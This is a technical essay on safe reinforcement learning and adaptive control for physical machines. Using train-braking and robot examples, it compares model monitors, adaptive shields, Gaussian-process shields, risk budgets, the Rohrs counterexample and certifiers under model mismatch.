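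In both tests the list contained the true model by design, so Fulton and Platzer had already proved that the car would not crash. A crash could only have revealed an error in the program, which was a real possibility because they translated the monitors into Python by hand and approximated continuous motion in discrete steps. The tests therefore illustrate the theorem and give some evidence that the code is right, but no evidence about how often a list that engineers write for a real road or railway would contain an accurate model.

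### A rate that is not on the list

Suppose the true braking rate is 5. After one second the train is moving at 15 m/s. The three models predicted exactly 16, 14 and 12, so the algorithm discards them all. This includes the model with B = 4, although a controller that assumed B = 4 would have kept the train safe.

In step 2, the algorithm keeps every action that all remaining models accept, so when no models remain, no monitor can reject anything and the learner may accelerate towards e. Platzer writes that if all the model assumptions are completely wrong, no amount of analysis will make the system safe and "magic is needed instead". Here, though, the assumptions were only slightly wrong, and the cautious one was wrong in the harmless direction.

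Designers can prevent this by letting each model cover a range of rates. With one model for rates from 4 to 6 and another for 6 to 8, a speed of 15 m/s rules out only the second, and the guarantee still holds. But the train must then keep 50 m clear at 20 m/s for as long as it runs on these rails, even though 40 m would be enough.

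## Narrowing a continuous range of models with data

µlearning can only discard a model or leave it unchanged, so it cannot narrow a model's range of braking rates to fit what the brakes actually deliver. The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues can. The ends of the range are numbers that the shield can tighten while the train runs, and one proof, completed at design time, covers every value they may take.

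### A proof with adjustable bounds

In one of their examples, the controller orders an acceleration u and the train responds with θu + φ. The factor θ describes how much of the order the train delivers, and φ is a constant push, for instance from the wind. Nobody knows either number, so the designers supply a lower bound θ_low, an upper bound θ_high and an upper bound φ_high. Full braking, ordered as u = −B, then slows the train at a rate of at least θ_low·B − φ_high. As long as this rate is positive, the invariant is

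x + v²/2(θ_low·B − φ_high) ≤ e.

If B is 8, θ_low is 0.5 and φ_high is 0, the train is guaranteed at least 4 m/s² of braking and needs 50 m clear at 20 m/s. If measurements raise θ_low to 0.6, the guaranteed braking rises to 4.8 m/s² and the train needs only 42 m. The upper bound θ_high matters when the train speeds up, because the train may accelerate more than the controller commanded.

The proof treats the bounds as symbols and assumes only that the true θ and φ lie within them, so the shield can use new values for the bounds at run time without a new proof. The designers also have to prove that the controller has at least one permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant, whereas µlearning assumes this.

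Tightening a bound must also never shrink the set of states that satisfy the invariant. New measurements arrive while the train is moving, so an update that shrank this set could leave a train that was safe a moment earlier with no proved way to stop. The invariant above meets this requirement because raising θ_low or lowering φ_high increases the braking rate the train can count on. An invariant that mistakenly used θ_high in place of θ_low would violate it, because lowering θ_high from 1 to 0.8 would lengthen the stopping distance from 25 to 31 m.

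### When the unknown is a function

The slope varies along the track, so a constant bound on its push has to cover the steepest stretch. Feng and colleagues therefore also allow the unknown to be a function f(x), the push from the slope at position x. Designers have to state F, the largest push anywhere on the track, and k, the most the push can change per metre.

In one case study, B is 4 m/s², F is 3 m/s² and k is 0.0025 m/s² per metre. If only F is known, the guaranteed braking is 1 m/s², so a train at 30 m/s needs up to 450 m to stop. Suppose measurements show that the push at the train's present position is at most 0.5 m/s². Over the next 450 m the push can grow by at most 450k, or 1.125 m/s², so it stays at or below 1.625 m/s². The guaranteed braking is then 2.375 m/s², and the train stops within 190 m. Repeating the calculation with 190 m instead of 450 m would give a still shorter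 distance, but the published shield does only one round.

The bound on the local push goes out of date as the train moves. At 30 m/s the push can grow by 0.075 m/s² every second, so the shield raises its bound at that rate until new measurements lower it.

### Bounds from noisy measurements

Suppose the train measures the push at position xᵢ and gets a reading ωᵢ that is too low by an unknown amount ηᵢ, the noise. The push at the train's present position x is then at most

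ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ.

The shield has no access to ηᵢ. But if the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, it exceeds σz with only a small probability ε, where z depends on ε. Replacing ηᵢ with σz gives a bound that is wrong with probability at most ε.

For a risk of one in a million, z is about 4.75. With σ = 0.5 m/s², the margin σz is 2.4 m/s², which makes a single reading nearly useless when F is only 3. Averaging n independent readings divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n, so the margin becomes

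σz/√n.

With 25 readings it is 0.48 m/s².

Using more readings can increase the margin, because older ones come from further back along the track. If a train takes a reading every 20 m, the last 25 readings were taken 240 m back on average, which adds 0.6 m/s² to the bound at k = 0.0025, for a total margin of about 1.08. Thirteen readings give 0.30 for distance and 0.66 for noise, or 0.96 in total, which is the smallest margin possible with equal weights. The shield can also use unequal weights λᵢ that sum to 1, in which case the noise margin is σz times the square root of Σλᵢ².

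The weights must be chosen before the values are seen. Suppose a controller takes 50 readings at one place, averages the lowest 25, and adds the margin of 0.48 m/s² for an average of 25 readings. The lowest 25 lie about 0.4 m/s² below the true value on average, which leaves only about 0.08 m/s² of the margin to cover random error. The bound is then wrong roughly one time in six, instead of one in a million.

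Feng and colleagues also forbid reusing a reading for a later decision. A favourable reading may have led the controller to accelerate, so the train's new position carries some information about the reading's value. Weights that depend on the position would then depend indirectly on that value.

A separate "inference policy" decides when to update a bound, which readings to include and how much risk to accept. It can be a neural network trained along with the controller, because it receives only where readings are available, not their values. A poor inference policy wastes readings and slows the train, but it cannot break the safety guarantee.

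### The risk budget

Each update may produce a wrong bound, and these risks add up. Designers therefore set a total risk budget at the start, typically around one in a million, and the shield subtracts each update's ε from it. The shield skips any update whose ε exceeds what remains. Once the budget is used up, the shield makes no further statistical inferences but keeps protecting the train with the bounds it has.

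Under the theorem, there is a probability of at least 1 minus the budget that every state the train reaches is safe. This holds if the train starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, the initial bounds are correct and the environment fits the model. The risk comes only from wrong inferences, since a train with correct bounds never passes e. A longer journey therefore doesn't weaken this guarantee, whereas it would weaken one that allows a small chance of failure at each step.

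Reducing the risk of an update from one in a million to one in a billion raises z from 4.75 to 6.0, so the margin grows by only 26 per cent. A thousand updates at the lower risk have a total risk of at most one in a million. But if designers set a separate risk limit for each trip, they have to add the limits together. At one in ten million per trip, the bound on the total risk reaches one in a thousand after 10,000 trips.

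### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues compared three learners in simulation: one with no shield, one with a fixed shield that never tightened its bounds, and one with an adaptive shield. All three learners could see inferred bounds, so the adaptive learner's advantage over the fixed one came from its shield. The table gives returns after training, averaged over three runs. Neither shielded learner crashed in any of these tests.

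| Task | Return, no shield | Crashes in training, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one known hill | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varying tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on varying tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 94 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 326 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

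On the single hill, the learner did not know the slope in advance. The measurement noise was uniform instead of normal, so the shield needed a general inequality to bound the average. The train earned 7.0 with Hoeffding's inequality. Chebyshev's inequality gives wider margins at such small risks, and with it the train earned 5.4 and gained nothing from its measurements.

The varying tracks tested the inference policy. With an accurate sensor and a slope that changed quickly, updating the bounds at every step earned 9.6 and updating every 20 steps earned 8.5. With a noisy sensor and a slope that changed slowly, updating at every step earned 6.4 and updating every 20 steps earned 8.7. The learned inference policy earned 9.1 in both settings, so it adapted well, though it earned slightly less than updating at every step when the sensor was accurate.

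In the aircraft task, each of two independent signals had a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly identifying an intruder as compliant with the collision avoidance rules. The budget for such errors was one in ten million per flight, so the shield needed both signals, which together had an error probability of one in a hundred million. Each signal also missed a compliant aircraft 10 per cent of the time, so the shield could recognise at most 81 per cent of compliant aircraft.

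On the tracks with the noisy sensor, a budget of one in ten per episode led to 124 crashes during training, and a budget of one in 1,000 led to an average of 0.3. There were no crashes with budgets of one in 100,000 or less. Reducing the budget to one in a billion lowered the return from 9.4 to 8.6. In the simulator, slope and noise stayed within the stated limits, so these tests do not show how the shield would perform if the designers had chosen the wrong limits.

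### Gaussian processes with a backup policy

An adaptive shield needs equations in which the designers have marked the unknown parts. Other methods learn the machine's whole response with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Once fitted to data, it predicts the next state for every state and action, with a standard deviation that is small near the data and grows farther away. A function called the kernel determines how quickly the standard deviation grows.

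Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues published an early method of this kind in 2017. Wendl, As and colleagues note in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) that it guaranteed safety and good final performance, but required someone to reset the machine by hand at every time step. It also had to divide the state space into cells to compute which states were safe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) relies on a backup policy instead. The designers need a simple controller to serve as this policy, and an invariant set, which is a set of states that the machine never leaves under that controller. They also need to know the size of disturbances and sensor noise. Before each action, the shield predicts the machine's states if it takes the learner's action and then follows the backup policy for N steps. The prediction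 for each step is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield permits the action only if every ellipsoid lies within the safe states and the last one lies inside the invariant set. For a train, this means checking that it could accelerate now and still brake in time, using a learned model in place of v²/2B.

Each check carries a small risk, and the risks of all steps add up. With a risk of one in 10,000 per step, the method guarantees at least a 90 per cent chance of staying safe over an episode of 1,000 steps. Feng and colleagues' method adds risk only when it changes a bound, but this one adds risk at every step. Designers can extend the guarantee to an unlimited time by reducing the permitted risk with each step.

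The guarantee also requires that the Gaussian process be well calibrated, meaning its errors stay within a stated multiple of its reported uncertainty, and that the predictions be close to normally distributed. Goodall tested the second assumption. In the obstacle-avoidance tasks, the test rejected normality for every prediction from step 12 to step 20, the final step. The departures were small, and the test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect small departures. However, the method relies on tail probabilities, where small departures can matter.

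Goodall ran ten simulated tasks five times each. At the end of training, the shielded learner stayed safe in all ten tasks, and in seven it earned or tied for the highest return among perfectly safe methods. But it violated constraints early in training, before the Gaussian process was well calibrated. The published algorithm also begins with a store of random experience, which must be collected without the shield's protection.

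On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed state variables, the shield overrode the learner's action at every step. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright and nothing for moving forward. Goodall designed the backup controller from a linear approximation of the simulator's own dynamics, which is one way an initial model can enter such a method indirectly.

Feng and colleagues object that guarantees from Gaussian processes rest on assumptions that are nearly impossible to check by experiment. This is a fair criticism of the kernel, although their own method also needs assumptions, in the form of the limits F and k. A railway can at least survey its track to find the steepest slope and the sharpest change in slope, but it has no comparable way to measure whether a kernel suits its trains.

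### Safe limits on expected cost

Two related methods from ETH Zurich keep a machine's expected cost below a limit in every training episode. This guarantee is stronger than one that covers only the finished policy, but it still allows individual accidents.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) start from a rough model, perhaps from a simulator, and a known bound on its error. They also assume that at least one policy keeps its expected cost below the limit, with some margin, under every model the error bound allows. Finding the worst model in a continuous range is usually intractable, so their algorithm draws M random functions from a Gaussian process around the rough model and accepts only policies that meet a slightly stricter limit under all M.

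If M is large enough, at least one of these functions is probably very close to the true dynamics, and the stricter limit allows for the remaining difference. As data arrive, the algorithm trims every function to fit the current uncertainty range, and it never has to identify the close one. This resembles µlearning, but the sampled functions only have to be close to the true dynamics, and the algorithm trims them instead of removing whole models.

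The number of functions the proof requires can be enormous. With n state variables, an error bound b and a permitted failure probability δ, it is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(b²/2 + c))),

where c grows as the required closeness increases. For b = 2, c = 3 and δ = 0.05, two state variables require about 66,000 functions and four require about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but a controller that uses fewer no longer has the guarantee from this theorem.

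The algorithm also has to explore. Whenever the most rewarding policy would provide too little information, the algorithm must choose one that passes through more uncertain situations and still meets the cost limit under every sampled function. It stops exploring when no such policy remains. The theorem guarantees that this happens after a finite number of episodes and that the final policy is close to the best one the learner could reach through a continuous series of safe policies.

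In simulations of a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the method stayed within the cost limit in every training episode. A version that checked only the average prediction exceeded the limit in both tasks. Vignola and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around tyres, updating its controls 60 times a second. Starting from recorded drives, the car improved its reward and stayed within the limit in three runs. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, so a positive limit allows some contact with the tyres. The car used a group of neural networks, which the safety theorem does not cover, instead of a Gaussian process.

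Wendl and colleagues begin with a policy prior, a cautious policy that meets the cost limit under every initially plausible model. Designers can train one in a simulator, provided they can bound how far the simulator differs from reality, or from recorded data. The theory also requires known limits on how sharply the dynamics, rewards and costs change. At each step, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the machine took the proposed action and then followed the prior. If the sum reaches the limit, the prior takes over. With a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 6, for example, the learner may take an action with an estimated future cost of 3, but not one with an estimate of 5. (Both estimates include the discount for later costs.)

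The pessimistic estimate is the cost that the average model predicts, plus a penalty for the model's uncertainty. As the uncertainty shrinks, the prior takes over less often. The algorithm trains the learner in simulated episodes that end whenever the prior would take over. The final reward is the amount the prior is guaranteed to earn from that point, so the learner benefits from finding a better route that doesn't trigger the prior. The theorem guarantees that the limit holds in every real episode with high probability and that the average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero.

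Wendl and colleagues trained priors under deliberately incorrect dynamics for five simulated tasks, then continued training under the correct dynamics. Their method stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks. In five runs on a real race car, starting with a prior from a simulator, it roughly doubled the reward and again stayed within the limit. These experiments also used neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. The safety proof requires this measure to cover the true error, which the experiments can support only for the conditions tested.

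### Known transitions, unknown probabilities

Some designers know every event that can happen but not how likely each one is. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (August 2026) study this case for environments with finitely many states. While the learner explores, their algorithm counts transitions, estimates the probabilities and periodically computes a new shield from the estimates. The shield permits an action if, after taking it, the machine can stay safe for the next h steps with at least a chosen probability. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those closest to the safest one.

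The estimates can be intervals. Suppose the probability that an action leads to an accident is estimated at between 10 and 30 per cent, and the designers accept at most 20. A robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound and permits it. Robust shields are safer at first, but they may block the actions that would provide the missing data. Optimistic shields avoid this problem but allow more danger at the start, when the least is known.

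The intervals narrow slowly. If 1,000 transitions share a total error probability of 5 per cent, Hoeffding's inequality puts each estimate within 0.23 of the true value after 100 trials of its action, and within 0.023 after 10,000. Brorholt and colleagues test variants of the method in several environments. They measure safety during and after training, and the effects of different estimators and update schedules.

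Even with perfect estimates, this shield would not guarantee that the risk over a whole run stays within the limit, because it assesses risk only from the current state, without counting the risks already taken. Under a limit of 10 per cent per decision, a machine that takes a 10 per cent risk and, if it survives, takes another has a total risk of 19 per cent.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can keep the total risk within a limit and also leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one, and the designers accept a 50 per cent chance of death. A policy that takes the fatal door in only one of the rooms meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both always kills the robot. When the robot is in one room, the shield can't observe what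 the policy would have done in the other. It must therefore block the fatal door in at least one room, which interferes with the acceptable policy that takes the fatal door only there.

Designers can still have a safe shield if they accept some unnecessary interference. Heck and colleagues build shields that account for past decisions and gradually permit more policies, while keeping the total risk below the limit. These shields need the true transition probabilities. If a machine has to estimate them, its designers must also allow for the risk that the estimates are wrong, as Feng and colleagues do with their budget.

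## When designers can characterise likely modelling errors

Candidate lists, limits on slope and error bounds for Gaussian processes all require someone to state in advance how a model may be wrong. Fulton and Platzer want machines to cope with situations "not anticipated by system designers", but their guarantee covers a situation only if some update anticipates it. Their requirement that designers can characterise "likely ways" in which a model will deviate is loose. It can be split into four conditions:

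- The designers know the form of the error, such as a wrong braking rate.
- Physics or measurement puts a bound on its size.
- The error shows before it does harm.
- At least one action is safe under every candidate model.

The safety theorem for µlearning does not need the third condition. If the accurate model is on the list, every action the controller takes is safe under that model, even if the controller never identifies it. The timing of learning affects performance, because a controller that learns late stays cautious for longer. It also affects safety when the error is not on the list.

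### Favourable and unfavourable errors

A train's load meets all four conditions. The braking rate is the braking force divided by the train's mass, so a force of 1,200 kN slows an empty 200-tonne train at 6 m/s² and a full 300-tonne train at 4 m/s². The modelling error is therefore a single number, and the rated load limits its size. A motor that pulls with 300 kN accelerates the empty train at 1.5 m/s² and the full one at 1 m/s², so the controller can detect the difference as the train leaves the platform. Until then, it can assume the train is full and allow the longer stopping distance.

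The slope of a surveyed track is nearly as easy. Friction is harder, because it sets a limit that the train reaches only when it brakes hard. A train that slows at 1 m/s² behaves the same whether the rails permit 4 m/s² or 8 m/s², so it can run this way for hours without producing any evidence about the limit. The designers need to schedule a hard braking test while there is still plenty of room to stop.

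Obstacles are manageable if they behave in only a few ways. Fulton and Platzer give the example of an obstacle that may stand still, move in a straight line or move sinusoidally. A robot that doesn't know which applies can stop, but stopping is safe in all three cases only if the safety property ignores obstacles that run into a stationary robot.

A missing state variable causes more trouble. Suppose a train's brakes deliver 6 m/s² when cold and 3 m/s² after a long descent, but the model includes only position and speed, not temperature. After one cold braking test in the morning, µlearning discards the model with B = 3. In the afternoon, the train descends a mountain and its brakes weaken to match the discarded model. The designers had included the correct value, but discarding a model permanently is justified only if the braking rate never changes.

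A list of likely modelling errors can also fail when people adapt to the system. If drivers learn that an automated car always yields, some will start to cut in front of it, and data collected before the car arrived will not include this behaviour. Designers can instead plan for the worst that the other cars' engines and tyres physically allow, but the resulting controller may be too cautious to join a busy road.

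A system can match all of the model's predictions even when its safety property is wrong. Suppose x is the position of an antenna 5 m behind the train's nose, and the designers forgot to account for the 5 m. The train stops at x = e with its nose 5 m past the limit. Every transition matches the model, so neither monitor detects a problem. Only a person who checks the property against its purpose can find this kind of error.

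### The Rohrs counterexample

In the early 1980s, engineers working on adaptive control learned how much harm a small omission from a model can do. Adaptive controllers adjust their own settings while they run. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces the field's motivation to aircraft autopilots. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several adaptive controllers stable for machines with unknown parameters.

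Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested such a controller on a very simple machine. According to the model, the machine's output y responds to the control input u as

y′ = −y + 2u.

The controller should make the machine follow a reference model with output m, which responds to a command r as

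m′ = −3m + 3r.

The controller sets u = k₁y + k₂r. An engineer who knew the machine's parameters would choose k₁ = −1 and k₂ = 1.5, which makes the two equations identical. The adaptive controller doesn't know them, so it adjusts both gains in response to the error ε = y − m:

k₁′ = −yε, k₂′ = −rε.

The stability proof for this case is short. The quantity

ε²/2 + (k₁ + 1)² + (k₂ − 1.5)²

changes at the rate −3ε², so it can never grow. The error and the gains therefore stay bounded. A similar argument works for other values of the machine's two parameters, provided the designers know the sign of the second.

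Rohrs and colleagues then added a short lag between the controller and the machine. The machine receives v instead of u, where

v″ + 30v′ + 229v = 229u.

For slowly changing inputs, v follows u with a delay of about 0.13 seconds. The machine takes about a second to respond, so an engineer might reasonably leave this lag out of the model. With fixed gains, the lag would do no harm, because the system is stable for any k₁ between about −17 and 0.5, and the ideal value of −1 is well inside that range.

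With adaptation, the system became unstable. Rohrs and colleagues started the gains at k₁ = −0.65 and k₂ = 1.14 and applied the command

r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t),

which oscillates about 2.6 times a second. At this frequency the lag delays the response by half a cycle, so the output falls when the command rises. Corrections that should have reduced the error reinforced it. The oscillation and the gains grew steadily, and then the system went unstable while the gains were still well within the range that is stable when fixed. At 8 radians per second, where the delay is 133 degrees instead of 180, a slightly larger command caused no instability.

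Designers can keep such commands away from a machine, but they can't keep disturbances away. In another simulation, the command was zero and a constant disturbance of 3 was added to the measured output. The reference output m is then zero, so the error equals the measured output and

k₁′ = −(measured output)².

The negative of a square is never positive, so k₁ can only fall. The output appeared settled for a long time while k₁ drifted towards the edge of the stable range. If the output is treated as settled at each moment, k₁ takes about 800 seconds to drift from −0.65 to −17. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the remaining disturbance. A disturbance of 0.3 would therefore take about 22 hours to cause instability, so an engineer who tested the controller for an afternoon would have seen no instability and approved it.

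*Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982), the conference version of this work, criticised the assumptions behind the earlier stability proofs as too restrictive for engineering. One key assumption was that the designers know the number of poles and zeros, which roughly means knowing how many state variables the machine has. The lag adds two state variables. (The 1983 version corrects errors that other researchers found in the early simulations.) Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) made the related point that small "parasitic" time constants can destroy a mathematical property on which the old proofs relied.

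The adaptive controller could handle any values of the two parameters, but no values made its model match the real machine. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) defines unmodelled dynamics as a plant whose model is "not in the model set". µlearning fails in the same way when its list contains no accurate model. Fulton and Platzer's system has the advantage of a model monitor, which could detect the lag soon after the input changes. But the monitor must tolerate ordinary measurement errors, and a wide tolerance could hide a lag of 0.13 seconds.

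### Remedies and what they require

Rohrs and colleagues reported that filtering the output or the error does not solve the problem. Later researchers proposed many changes to the adaptation rule. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) describes most of the earlier changes as qualitative or local, and notes that they often needed a command with enough variation.

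Their own remedy is to limit the gain. The rule slows the adaptation as k₁ approaches the limit and stops it there. For the Rohrs machine, they set the limit at 16.7, just inside the stable range, and kept k₂ fixed at 1.5. They prove that all signals then stay bounded for any bounded command. In a simulation with the original command, k₁ came close to its limit after 1,377.5 seconds and stayed there, and the system remained bounded. When they removed the limit, the system became unstable.

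A proof that signals stay bounded doesn't show that they stay within safe limits. With the constants that Hussain and colleagues give for this example, the bound in the proof is more than 20 million times the largest command. The simulated signals stayed far smaller, but a designer who needs a proof that x never passes e can't use this one.

The limit also has to suit the particular lag. Rohrs and colleagues tried a second machine with a slower, less damped lag, v″ + 8v′ + 100v = 100u. For that machine the stable range ends at a gain of about 4.4, so a limit of 16.7 would not prevent instability. Engineers can therefore choose a suitable limit only if they can describe the error in advance, including the form of the lag and roughly how slow and how lightly damped it may be.

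Recent theorems still have this structure. *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (2025) obtains an unusually strong combination of robustness properties by considering only a special class of unmodelled dynamics. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a much wider range of machines, but only while the unmodelled part stays below a threshold δ₀. It also warns that a larger neural-network model may leave a smaller error but can also lower δ₀, so a more accurate model does not necessarily give a more robust controller.

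### What data can refute

Engineers can refute a model by observing a single transition that it forbids, but no finite number of observations can confirm it, because the machine may behave differently in a state that nobody has tried.

*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalises this for robots trained in simulation. Before such a robot carries out a short fixed sequence of commands, a program called a certifier should compute a "tube", which is a set of states for each time step that contains every state the robot might be in. The certifier has the simulator's equations and a few isolated measurements, each showing how the real robot moved in a single step.

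Suppose the plan passes through a state and command that nobody has measured. If an error function fits the data, then adding or subtracting a smooth bump of height a that is zero except close to the unmeasured point gives two new functions that fit equally well, so the certifier can't distinguish them. But the states they predict after that step are 2a apart, so a tube that contains both must be at least 2a wide, and the data place no limit on a.

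Huang and colleagues call the result a trilemma. When a plan enters a region without data, a deterministic certifier cannot have all three of these properties: its tubes are correct for every model error consistent with the data, their width is finite, and it places no restriction on the error away from the data. Without the first, it may confidently certify a plan that fails. Without the second, it must decline to certify the plan or return a useless tube. Without the third, it relies on an assumption about the error away from the data.

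Assuming a smooth, bounded error makes the necessary width finite but not zero. Later steps can also magnify the difference. If each step multiplies it by 1.2, an unresolved error of 1 cm grows to about 6 cm in ten steps.

Their certifier, ForeReach, requires the designers to supply a limit L on how quickly the error changes from one state and command to another. It then checks whether the data contradict L. Take the track from the last section, where the push from the slope changes by at most 0.0025 m/s² per metre, and suppose that readings are within 0.05 m/s² of the truth. Two readings taken 40 m apart can then differ by at most

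0.0025 × 40 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.20 m/s².

Readings of 0.10 and 0.50 show that the limit or the noise bound is wrong. Readings of 0.10 and 0.25 are consistent with both, but a short steep ramp could still lie between them. In experiments on two benchmark systems, methods that calibrated their tubes on past errors sometimes kept narrow tubes that no longer contained the robot's path. ForeReach did not certify in such regions until it had relevant data, but it also failed when the researchers gave it a wrong L.

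Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, reach a similar conclusion about learning during operation. They prove that a learner confined to the largest zone it knows to be safe cannot enlarge that zone unless it can use data from inside the zone to infer something about the outside, which requires an assumption of continuity.

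Designers also need to justify a parameter's starting range. In *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026) criticise adaptive methods that simply assume a set containing the true parameters. For linear systems, they construct the set from data so that it contains the true parameters with a stated probability. Its width shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples. This improves on guessing, but the method still assumes linearity and a known bound on disturbances. Designers also need an upper limit on the size of the true parameters, because that size appears in the formula for the set's width. The method also needs initial data collected before the safe controller is running.

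### Evidence before commitment

The model monitor checks a motion only after it happens, so a train at 20 m/s with half-second cycles travels 10 m before the monitor can report an error.

To benefit from a monitor, designers have to reserve room for the detection delay as well as for the fallback. In the earlier example, the train whose only model has B = 8 starts to brake 25 m before e, but greasy rails reduce the rate to 4. After half a second, or one monitoring cycle, the train has covered 9.5 m and is moving at 18 m/s instead of the predicted 16. If it also has an emergency brake that delivers 6 m/s² on any rails, it needs 27 m to stop but has only 15.5 m left. It would have stopped in time if it had started braking 36.5 m before e. If the sensors are noisy and the monitor needs two cycles to confirm the error, the train has to start braking 39.3 m before e.

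Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, asks when a controller can collect enough evidence before it commits. Saligrama defines commitment as the first action after which there is no longer a safe way to continue under some alternative model, so the deadline comes before the accident. The train commits when it gives up the stopping distance that the cautious model requires, and the observation produced by that action arrives too late to justify it.

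In some systems the controller can never collect enough evidence. Saligrama's example is a device that may be healthy or worn. In each of T rounds, the controller chooses a command u between 0 and U and earns a reward of u. A worn device heats up, using θu² of a thermal reserve d₀, while a healthy one has θ = 0. The controller observes only θu plus noise with standard deviation σ. It must stay safe with high probability on either kind of device.

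Larger commands reveal more, but heat and evidence both grow with u². Before the controller exceeds what a worn device could tolerate, the total evidence, measured as a KL divergence, is at most

θd₀/2σ².

This does not depend on T, so waiting doesn't help. If the permitted probability of failure is 1/T², the evidence needed to treat the device as healthy grows as 2 log T.

For θ = 1, d₀ = 2, σ = 1 and U = 1, the available evidence is at most 1, but the controller would need about 14 over 1,000 rounds. A controller that knew the device was healthy would earn 1,000, while one that always allowed for wear would earn at most about 45. Saligrama's theorem implies that every safe learner falls short of 1,000 by at least about 175 on a healthy device. The designers had described both possible models correctly but lacked a safe experiment, which a separate sensor for the thermal reserve could provide.

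Braking is a favourable case. Suppose a vehicle repeatedly enters a 50 m stretch before a wall, choosing its entry speed each time and then braking fully. If its designers know only that its braking deceleration B is at least 4 m/s², it starts at 20 m/s. Each run gives a new measurement of B, and the controller raises the entry speed according to a cautious estimate of B. If B is really 6 m/s², the speed approaches 24.5 m/s, the highest that is safe. Saligrama proves that the total shortfall over T runs grows only in proportion to √(T log T), so the average shortfall per run tends to zero.

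This works because full braking is both the safe action and the informative one. It also requires that B stay constant between runs and that the vehicle return to the same starting point. Brakes that heat up on each run would violate the first requirement.

### Wrong in the cautious direction

A controller can be safe even when there is evidence against its model. Yang and colleagues represent an uncertain model as a function that gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. The model is accurate, or "well-calibrated" in their terms, if the true next state is always in the set. A model that fails this test can still keep the machine safe if its errors are pessimistic.

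The reason lies in what Yang and colleagues call a feasible zone, a collection of permitted state-action pairs. All its states satisfy the safety constraint, and every next state that the model allows is again a state in the zone. A well-calibrated model therefore keeps the true next state in the zone, but a wrong model can do so as well. Safety requires only that,

for every permitted pair (x, u), the true next state f(x, u) is a state in the zone.

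A model may predict the wrong state without compromising safety, provided that the real system stays within the region the model was used to protect. For example, the train may brake at 5 m/s² when the candidate values were exactly 4, 6 and 8. Under the model with B = 4, the zone contains states with x + v²/8 ≤ e. When the train brakes at 5, x grows at rate v and v²/8 shrinks at rate 1.25v, so the sum falls and the train stays in the zone. The exact model monitor still rejects B = 4, because the train slows more than that model predicts.

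Designers can avoid this false alarm with a one-sided monitor. For a braking train, it would reject only speeds above the one predicted with B = 4. This still catches dangerous errors at the first observation, long before the train leaves the zone.

However, someone has to know which direction of error is cautious. A cautious model assumes a lower braking rate than the real one and a higher acceleration rate. If another train follows closely behind, unexpectedly strong braking is also dangerous, so no single braking rate is cautious for both trains and the model needs a range. The machine also cannot verify the condition from having stayed in the zone so far, because the condition covers every permitted pair, including those it has not tried.

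### When every candidate has failed

An empty list lifts every restriction in the published µlearning algorithm, so a practical design needs an explicit rule for this case.

If the evidence eliminates every candidate, one possibility is to restore the original list and act safely under all of it. Saligrama uses this rule for a controller that has to find which of several components is faulty. It makes sense there because one component must be faulty, so an empty list can only mean that noise eliminated the right one. A list of braking rates, however, may never have included the true rate. If B is 5, restoring the candidates 4, 6 and 8 makes the controller safe, provided the train still has the stopping distance that B = 4 requires. If B is 2, a train that starts to brake 50 m before e at 20 m/s passes e at about 14 m/s.

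The controller can also widen a model to fit its observations. Suppose the train slows from 20 to 18 m/s in one second, but the most cautious candidate model predicted 16 m/s. Adding a forward push of up to 2 m/s² to that model explains the observation and lowers the guaranteed braking rate to 2 m/s². If the designers' proof for the disturbance model treats the size of the push as a symbolic parameter, it already covers the new value. At that rate, the train needs 81 m to stop from 18 m/s. Its earlier actions determine whether it has that much room, and one observation can't rule out a larger push later.

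A backup policy may do better if it relies on different assumptions from the models. For example, an emergency brake that doesn't depend on the grip between wheel and rail is still useful when the wheel-brake models have failed. The policy prior of Wendl and colleagues relies on the same assumptions as the models, because its guarantee covers only the initially plausible ones and no longer holds when observations rule them all out.

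When ForeReach declines to certify a plan, it records whether the data contradicted the error limit, the plan left the region that the limit covers, or the tube came too close to an obstacle. Engineers can then set a new limit, collect more data or widen the clearance. Declining is safe if the robot has not started to move. A robot already in motion needs a fallback ready before the last candidate plan fails, because it may then have only one control cycle to act.

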